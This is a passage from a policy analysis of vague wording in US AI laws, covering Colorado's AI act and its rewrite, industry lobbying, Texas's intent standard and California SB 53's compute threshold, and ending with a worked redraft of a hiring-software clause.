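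Some of the proposals were themselves unclear. The associations wanted to add "other internal business operations tools" to the list of excluded technologies, which would arguably cover résumé scorers. They also wanted the act to presume that a system met the risk-management requirements if it followed a recognized framework "or parts thereof", without specifying which parts. The second proposal fits Edelman's explanation well because it would have turned companies' existing practices into proof of compliance.

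The best of the 33 proposals was probably the one that defined "algorithmic discrimination" as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. It would have settled the doubt about the word "unlawful" before the Justice Department's case came to depend on it.

#### What the consumer groups wanted

Consumer and labour groups did not ask for narrower terms either. Their letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), urged legislators to keep the act's broad definition of covered systems because it made the law harder to evade. In its slides for the December meeting, the Public Interest Coalition said most of its members would go further and cover any automated system that "influences" an important decision, a term at least as vague as "substantial factor".

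The two sides also disagreed about who should clear up the remaining doubts. The consumer groups wanted the Attorney General to keep the power to write rules interpreting the act. The business groups would have allowed rules that implement the act but not rules that add requirements. The business groups' concern about unlimited power was legitimate, though companies that found the act vague had good reason to want an official with wide authority to explain it.

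All of this fits the compromise explanation better than the others, but there is no good evidence that Colorado's legislators chose "substantial factor" because both sides could accept it. The term was more broad than vague, and the argument about it came afterwards.

#### What they got

The Colorado Technology Association was part of the working group that drafted the 2026 replacement, and it voted to advance the framework because of the framework's "targeted revisions", according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) attributed the rewrite to disagreements over liability and scope. The new law gave companies much of what they had asked for in 2024, and sometimes more.

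| Request in December 2024 | Result in the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Start on 1 February 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| 90 days to correct a violation | 60 days |
| No duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General | Duty removed |
| Recognized frameworks count as risk management | Risk-management duty removed altogether |
| No more than one impact assessment a year | Assessments removed altogether |
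| Replace the right to appeal with a chance to complain to the Attorney General | Refused; people can still ask for human review in some cases |

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the removed duties as the most burdensome to comply with. The match doesn't prove that these proposals caused the changes, since legislators were under other pressures too. But legislators replaced the definition that companies had called unclear with another unclear one, "materially influence", while removing most of the expensive duties.

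### Haste and the lobbying record

Haste explains some of the flaws in the 2024 act. Legislators passed it 28 days after its introduction, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *SB24-205 Opposition Testimony* (2024) objected that Coloradans had not properly vetted the bill. With more time, legislators might have caught mistakes such as a list of exclusions that excluded almost nothing. But haste can't explain why the same wording survived for two more years, when legislators had a task force, a regular session and a special session to fix it.

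The lobbying records also show how fast the bill moved. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the bill's registered lobbyists, with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce starting on 7 May, one day before the final vote, and the computer industry group CCIA starting on 24 May, a week after the governor signed the bill.

More than 80 clients had lobbyists registered on it that spring. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Uber, hospitals, insurers, banks, two airlines and several unions. Among the first 80 or so in the listing:

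- About half, including Google, Microsoft and the Colorado Technology Association, wanted to amend the bill.
- Eleven opposed it at some point, including the Denver chamber and a trade group for consumer electronics companies.
- Only one, Consumer Reports, registered in support.
- Most of the rest were monitoring it.

These figures count clients, not money, so they show how widespread companies' interest in the bill was, but not how hard they lobbied. A client that is "monitoring" may have done almost nothing. Not all opponents were businesses. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, registered against the bill in April, and a Colorado General Assembly (2024) record shows its representative testifying against it. By 6 May the federation had changed its position to amending and then to monitoring. Unions may oppose a bill because they think it is too weak, so opponents did not necessarily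 all want less regulation.

### From unclear state laws to federal preemption

Business groups also complained that companies would face a different AI law in every state. Before the bill passed, the Denver chamber warned of a "patchwork of state legislation" and pointed to work already under way in Washington. Governor Polis shared this worry and urged the federal government to act when he signed the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*.

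This became an argument for federal preemption. If every state uses its own undefined phrase, a company that operates nationally has to guess at dozens of meanings, while a single federal rule would leave it only one to interpret. President Trump made this patchwork argument directly in his December 2025 executive order, claiming that differing state laws are hardest on start-ups. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one relied on a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

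The argument for federal preemption mixes up two problems, unclear wording and laws that differ from place to place. New York City's and Illinois's tests for hiring tools are both fairly clear, but they treat the same software differently. Better drafting would not help an employer who objects to that difference. A single law covering many countries can also be hard to interpret, as the EU's definition of an AI system shows. Federal preemption would end the differences between state and local laws, but it would end the uncertainty only if Congress replaced those laws with something clearer or with nothing.

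The federal case against Colorado has also moved away from unclear wording. The administration objected in the executive order that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push AI models to give false answers, and the Justice Department argued in xAI's case that the act itself discriminated. The administration's new proposal named the ban even though Colorado had repealed it, and the headline of Sequeira's July 2026 report described the proposal as targeting state laws "over ideology". Colorado seems to have stayed in the proposal as an example of what the administration wants to prevent elsewhere, and redrafting the act would not have changed that.

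### Small firms and delays

The best argument for taking complaints about clarity seriously is that uncertainty hurts small firms the most. Suppose a company pays a lawyer $20,000 to work out whether the law covers its hiring software. That is $2 per worker at a company with 10,000 employees and $1,000 per worker at one with 20. A large company can also negotiate with its vendor for documents or build its own tool, while a small one usually has to take what the vendor offers. An exemption for small firms helps only partly, because a firm still has to find out whether it qualifies.

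The logic is sound, but the industry documents described here give no figure for the cost. Small firms were also not the associations' top priority. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), a presentation for the Colorado Technology Association and its partners, listed small-business exceptions among the proposals "subject to further review". Its key proposals included narrower definitions, a chance to correct violations and an end to self-reporting. These would have helped small firms, but also large ones such as Google.

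Colorado's task force couldn't agree on how to treat small firms. Some members wanted to extend the exemption to developers, and others thought this would undermine accountability, according to Byte Back. One member suggested exempting nobody and scaling the duties to a company's size. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, argued that the number of people a company affects matters more than its size. Her example was Pied Piper, the fictional start-up in the TV comedy *Silicon Valley*, which has few staff and millions of users. Her argument is strong for developers but weaker for a 20-person dental practice that uses software to screen applicants for receptionist jobs.

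In August 2025, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* asked for a "short pause" so that legislators could make changes deliberately. Critics of the lobbying reply that each delay leaves people without protection. In the eleven months between the act's original start date and its replacement's, a Coloradan rejected for a flat or a loan with the help of software has no right under either law to an explanation, a correction or an appeal. Older discrimination laws still apply, but they are hard to use for people who don't know that software was involved.

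Stoyanovich told New York's department that she and her colleagues had tested two personality-assessment products, Crystal and Humantic AI. Crystal often gave a different personality profile for the same résumé when it was a PDF instead of plain text. Humantic AI could give a job seeker different profiles from a résumé and a LinkedIn page. A right to an explanation and a human review would help someone rejected because of such a profile. The tests don't show how many people lost jobs this way, and the harm from delaying a law that grants these rights also depends on whether companies would have obeyed it. After New York's law took effect, very few employers published an audit.

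Stoyanovich also complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion of New York's rules, while job candidates had barely taken part. The rejected applicants who lose most from a delay are hard to organize because most never learn that a law would have helped them, whereas companies know which duties a delay spares them.

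## Which drafting practices reduce ambiguity?

Settling the meaning of a law in advance has drawbacks. Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, classified laws by when somebody decides what they require. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires. This distinction doesn't depend on how detailed a law is, since a rule can be one number or fifty pages.

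Precise rules cost more to write than vague ones, but people need less legal advice to follow them. Suppose an agency could spend $2 million working out exactly when a hiring score counts as "substantial", and that each employer would otherwise pay a lawyer $20,000 for an opinion. If 5,000 employers needed an opinion, the vague word would cost them $100 million, so writing the rule would save money overall. If only 20 did, it would cost them $400,000, which is less than the cost of writing the rule.

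By this reasoning, laws on hiring software should use rules, and laws on the few companies that train the most powerful AI models can use standards. Legislators have often done the reverse. Thousands of employers have to interpret "substantially assist" or "materially influence", while California set an exact numerical threshold for a handful of developers.

Rules also have drawbacks that don't appear in this arithmetic. They cover some harmless things and miss some harmful ones, and people can deliberately stay just outside them. New York City employers, for example, can do this by giving a score 45% of the weight and an interview 55%. Rules also go out of date, especially when the subject changes as quickly as AI.

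### How good the evidence is

The evidence comes from a handful of laws with different subjects, enforcers and politics, and nobody has tested different drafts of the same AI law on two groups of companies. None of the practices below therefore rates better than "fair", which means that two or more laws support the same conclusion and the reason is clear. "Weak" means that only one law or reasoning alone supports the conclusion.

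| Practice | Laws that used it | Result so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the decision instead of the technology | Colorado | Fewer arguments about what AI is, more about reliance | Fair |
| List excluded tools | New York City, Colorado, EU | Several exclusions did little or nothing | Fair, mostly of failure |
| Borrow terms that courts have already read | Illinois, Colorado, Minnesota, Hawaii | Depends on where the term came from | Fair |
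| Require intent | Texas | A clearer duty that covers much less | Weak |
| Give examples and presumptions | Colorado | Untested until 2027 | Weak |
| Finish binding rules well before the start date | Almost none | Late rules did harm in three places | Fair on the harm, weak on the cure |
| Allow time to correct violations | Colorado, Texas | Makes a wrong guess cheaper without settling the meaning | Weak |
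| Set a numerical threshold | California, New York, EU | Clear on most cases, but can miss its target | Fair |
| Test a draft on concrete cases | No legislature discussed here | Unknown | Weak |

### Choosing what to define

In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argued that there may be no right legal definition of robots or AI, because any definition will soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They wanted laws to regulate conduct where possible. If a law has to distinguish robots from other things, they thought that courts should usually do so case by case and that any written definition should come from regulators and be short-lived. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett recommended that legislators avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and instead name the techniques, uses or capabilities that create the risk.

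The cases partly support this advice. The EU's definition of an AI system has left banks unsure whether it covers a decades-old kind of credit scorecard. The definition in Colorado's 2026 law requires only personal data and computation, so few companies have reason to argue about whether their product is AI. The law's list of covered decisions matters more, and both sides had come closest to agreeing on that term.

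But defining the decision removes only one of the two main disputes. If a law covers any computation that contributes to a decision, people can still dispute how much it must contribute. Unless the drafter adds exclusions, the law also covers very simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that drops applicants without a driving licence.

Lists of exempt tools have worked badly. Colorado's 2024 list exempted calculators and spell-checkers unless they did something that would have made them high-risk anyway. The 2026 law repeats the mistake for academic administration. The EU's exclusion for convenience software does not apply if a fault could endanger someone, and New York City's list exempts only tools with no material impact on people.

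Drafters could catch most of these errors by naming, for each exclusion on the list, one product that the law would cover without it. They could not have done this for the calculators in Colorado's 2024 act. They could easily do it for the advertising exclusion in the 2026 law, which removes software that chooses who sees a job advertisement. However, companies will try to fit their products into an exclusion that narrows the law's coverage. A vendor can relabel a résumé scorer as a tool that "organizes" applications, and someone then has to decide what "organizes" means.

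### Borrowed terms and intent

A drafter who borrows a phrase from an older law also gets the judgments that interpreted it. Illinois put its AI rule for employers inside its existing Human Rights Act, so courts can look to earlier cases on discriminatory effects, even though the new notice requirement lacks details. Colorado borrowed "reasonable care" from negligence law, but this helped less because no court had applied that phrase to bias in software.

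Borrowing a phrase from a law with a different purpose can be worse than inventing one. Minnesota's definition of "intimate part", which comes from its sexual assault offences, can cover a picture of someone in shorts. In Hawaii, the problem was instead that a court had already found the state's definition of "advertisement" precise, so the judge refused to narrow it when the state asked.

Texas tried to avoid arguments about effects by requiring intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and effective 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. An earlier Texas bill, filed in December 2024, was much more like Colorado's 2024 act, with duties for high-risk systems.

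Limiting the Texas ban to intentional discrimination means a company does not have to work out how large a gap between groups is too large, or how much testing counts as reasonable care. It also leaves some unequal outcomes uncovered. Suppose an employer buys a résumé scorer that selects women at 60% of the rate for men, and never checks its results. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the employer would have been expected to look for the problem, but it has almost certainly not broken the Texas ban, because it did not intend the result.

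Intent can also be unclear. If the employer learns about the gap in March and keeps using the scorer until December, it has accepted the result but may not have wanted it. In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing about an unequal effect is not enough to prove intentional discrimination under the Constitution. The state must have acted because of that effect. A Texas court might well borrow that test. The law has been in force for less than a year, so a lack of disputes about it would prove little.

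### Examples, presumptions and published readings

A presumption like Colorado's determines who must produce evidence about a disputed word without defining it. This suits cases where only one side can know the facts, such as what a recruiter read, but Colorado has not yet enforced its version.

Examples take less work to write, and they settle the cases they describe. Colorado's example of a hiring manager who interviews everyone and also looks at the scores will reassure employers that do the same. An employer that interviews half the applicants learns less from it. Examples are most useful for borderline cases, but agencies often choose easy ones because nobody objects to them.

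California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to publish certain facts about each new model. It specifies that they can do so within a larger document, such as a system card (the safety report that many developers release with a model), so they don't have to guess whether that format is acceptable.

The other technique makes the company write down its own interpretation. Under California's SB 53, developers must issue a new report when they release a "substantially modified" model, a phrase as vague as any in Colorado's law. But the largest developers must also explain in a public safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and must comply with that framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws. The state can therefore hold a company to its stated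 reading, whereas New York City's employers never had to publish theirs. Companies may, however, choose undemanding readings that the state comes to accept as what the law requires.

### Time to comply

Clear rules help only if companies have them before they must comply. New York City adopted its final definition about three months after its law took effect, Illinois withdrew its proposed notice rules while its law stayed in force, and Colorado left companies 43 days to prepare. A statute could avoid this by setting its compliance deadline a fixed period, such as 180 days, after the agency adopts final rules.

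Tying a law's start date to an agency's action gives opponents of the law a reason to slow the agency down, so the statute also needs a latest start date. Under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the EU's high-risk rules, those on uses such as recruitment would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that supporting measures such as standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators kept only the 2027 date. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around, but it does not guarantee that the standards will be ready.

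A statute should also specify what happens if an agency fails to act. Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on frontier models, would have required a state agency to set new thresholds by 1 January 2027. If the agency missed the date, an existing definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, so the provision is untested, but it is easy to copy.

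Cure periods, which give a company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it, are easier to get through a legislature. Colorado and Texas both allow 60 days. But cure periods don't clarify vague terms, and they can reduce the incentive to comply. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a law covers its software. It expects compliance to cost $30,000, and it expects the state to catch a violation 40% of the time and fine it $200,000. Without a cure period, the expected fine for not complying is $40,000, so the company saves money by complying. With a cure period, if the company could fix the violation in time for the same $30,000, waiting to be caught would have an expected cost of $6,000.

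- Without a cure period, ignoring the law costs 0.5 × 0.4 × $200,000 = $40,000 on average, so the company complies.
- With one, the company can wait for a letter and comply then, at an average cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × $30,000 = $6,000.

People the software rejected before the correction get nothing from it. The letters could still help settle the law's meaning, since each one gives a company the enforcer's reading of the statute. Other companies would benefit only if the state published the letters with the names removed.

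SB 53 has a narrower protection that avoids some of this. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception doesn't protect a developer that waits for a letter before complying.

### A clear line at 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Their developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

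New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 used the same 10²⁶ figure but also required that training cost more than $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which supports the emphasis on transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

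#### What counts toward the total

A number leaves little to argue about, unlike "materially influence". California's drafters also specified that the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, so the law covers the model. Without the instruction to include later modifications, the developer could have counted only the original run.

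Some gaps remain:

- **Data from another model.** A developer may run a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. The statute doesn't mention the computing that produces those examples. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act dealt with part of this by separately covering models that developers "distil" from a frontier model, meaning train on its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million.
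- **Two developers.** Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, and company B trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. The result appears to be a frontier model, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But A's own model is under the line, and the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". B used only 3 × 10²⁵, so there may be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court could avoid this by counting A's work toward B's total.
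- **The size of each operation.** Chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the statute counts every operation equally. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, puts Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast with the smaller numbers. The same machines running for the same month could therefore perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations in one format, which is under the line, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in the other.

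These are problems for a few models near the line, and lawyers could fix each of them with a sentence.

The revenue figure is easier to check, but it produces some odd results. It depends on the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue goes from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 does not become a "large" developer until January 2028. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing never becomes one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* raises the concern that firms will stay just below one threshold or the other.

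#### How the line missed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about ways to slow AI development. It doesn't focus on SB 53, but it disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. According to a clarification that backslashN reports, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so these models fall below 10²⁶ whether or not later training is counted.

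California's SB 53 therefore does not cover most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released this year. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because Nesov guesses that its largest models are above the threshold, but its duties apply only to those models. For models below the threshold, SB 53 does not require a release report, and it "encourages" but does not require developers to report serious incidents.

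Anthropic has voluntarily published safety reports on its models, but one company's reports are a weak defence of the line. The legislature passed SB 53 partly because, according to its findings, not all developers were reporting consistently.

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Nesov estimates that techniques which became available in 2026 cut the computing power needed to about a third. If that is right, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations before would now need about 10²⁶. The number in the statute has stayed the same, but it now corresponds to a more capable model.

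Legislators had some warning about the 10²⁶ threshold. By early March 2025, more than six months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic also said future models would be much bigger, which made the threshold look like a reasonable forecast. Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models were typically too high, so outsiders thought the law covered more than it did.

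#### Changing the number

The drafters expected the definition to become outdated, so SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline, four weeks after Kaplan's article appeared. Only the legislature can make the changes. An earlier version of the bill, described in a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, would have let the Attorney General update the definition by rule. Legislators had removed that power by September, which kept them in control of who the law covers but made corrections slower.

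The statute directs the department to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify. These criteria are good, but they conflict with one another and with the aim of covering frontier models.

| Measure | Can a developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mostly | Not without the developer's records | Less and less |
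| Cost of training | Roughly | Not without the developer's records | Poorly, since costs fall |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Often | Only indirectly |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Not without the developer's records | Partly |
| Score on capability tests | No | Yes, once the model is public | Best of the five |

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November as a basis for common limits, but it has the same weakness as computing power. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article showing that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.90, but scored 137 on a broad index of capability against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

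Lowering the number would be simpler. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could burden small developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens this point, because a model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations is less than ten times the threshold. The concern about small developers is still fair, but a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

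A lower computing threshold would also go out of date. A better fix is probably to cover a model if it passes either a computing threshold or a published score on capability tests. Developers would know before training whether a model would pass the computing threshold, and the test score would catch efficient models that the threshold misses. But using test scores would lead to disputes over which tests to use and how hard a developer must try to get a high score.

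California may abandon the line for some purposes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that would cover a two-person start-up, so "AI companies" would need its own definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to answer.

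### Redrafting a reliance clause

Hiring laws have no obvious number like 10²⁶, but a drafter can still replace the word of degree. Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> An employer must explain its rejection of a job applicant if an automated tool substantially assisted the decision.

Drafters can reduce ambiguity by naming the software's output. Replacing "an automated tool" with "software that produced a score, rank or recommendation about that applicant" excludes spell-checkers, calendars and forecasts of how many staff a shop needs, without a list of exclusions. The new wording opens a dispute about summaries, because "nine years in nursing" is not a recommendation but "seems unreliable" might be one.

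The second step is to replace the word of degree with an event. The drafter deletes "substantially assisted the decision" and writes "and, before the rejection, someone who took part in the decision saw that output, or someone used it to choose which applications that person would see". Nobody then has to judge how much the score mattered, and Ana and Ben's employer must explain its rejections whether the score counts for 40%, 33% or 5%. The new wording is much broader. It also covers companies whose recruiters glance at scores and ignore them, and those companies will reasonably complain.

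Step 3 adds an exception that employers can prove: "This duty does not apply if the person who made the decision had recorded it, with reasons, before seeing the output." This answers the complaint and gives employers something definite to do. The new disputes are about evidence, such as whether a recruiter wrote the note before seeing the output and whether "not a good fit" counts as a reason.

A bill is less ambiguous if it says who has the duty, for example, "The employer is the company that would have employed the applicant, whoever ran the software." Under this wording, the hiring company has the duty even if a staffing agency passes on three names and keeps the scores. But the company may then lack the information it needs for the explanation, so the bill would also have to make the agency hand it over.

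The clause now looks finished, and each change seems sensible on its own. But running it on a few cases shows a mistake.

| Case | Original clause | Clause after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The score counts for 5% of the total | Unclear | Covered |
| Software ranks 300 people, a recruiter reads the top 20, and the applicant was 150th | Probably covered | Covered |
| The recruiter writes down a rejection, then looks at the score | Unclear | Not covered |
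| A tool that only corrects spelling in the recruiter's notes | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Software rejects everyone who scores below 50, and no person looks at any of the applications | Covered | **Not covered** |

The last case is the clearest one under the original wording, but the redraft no longer covers it. Step 2 requires a person to see the output or choose what another person sees, so it cannot apply when no person takes part. The redraft therefore needs a fifth step, "or the software rejected the applicant without a person deciding". That leaves a small new question about a clerk who approves 200 rejections with one click, though the clerk would usually have seen the output and so be covered by step 2.

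The exercise takes an afternoon and is most useful when people who want the law to fail choose some of the cases. Legislators could also ask a panel of employers, applicants and lawyers for verdicts, then use Dong and colleagues' formula to score how much the panel disagrees. A committee could test two drafts on the same cases to see whether the new one reduced disagreement and which readers changed their verdicts. The committee would also notice immediately if the new draft was clear to everyone but covered far fewer people.

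There is little evidence on whether scoring drafts would help. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) scored a whole bill, a version of SB 53, against a set of principles, but the published analysis is the unedited output of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1. This method might help a drafter find a missing definition, but a legislature cannot learn from it how employers or judges will read the text. Nobody has yet shown, for this method or for Dong and colleagues' formula, that a draft with a better score leads to fewer disputes.
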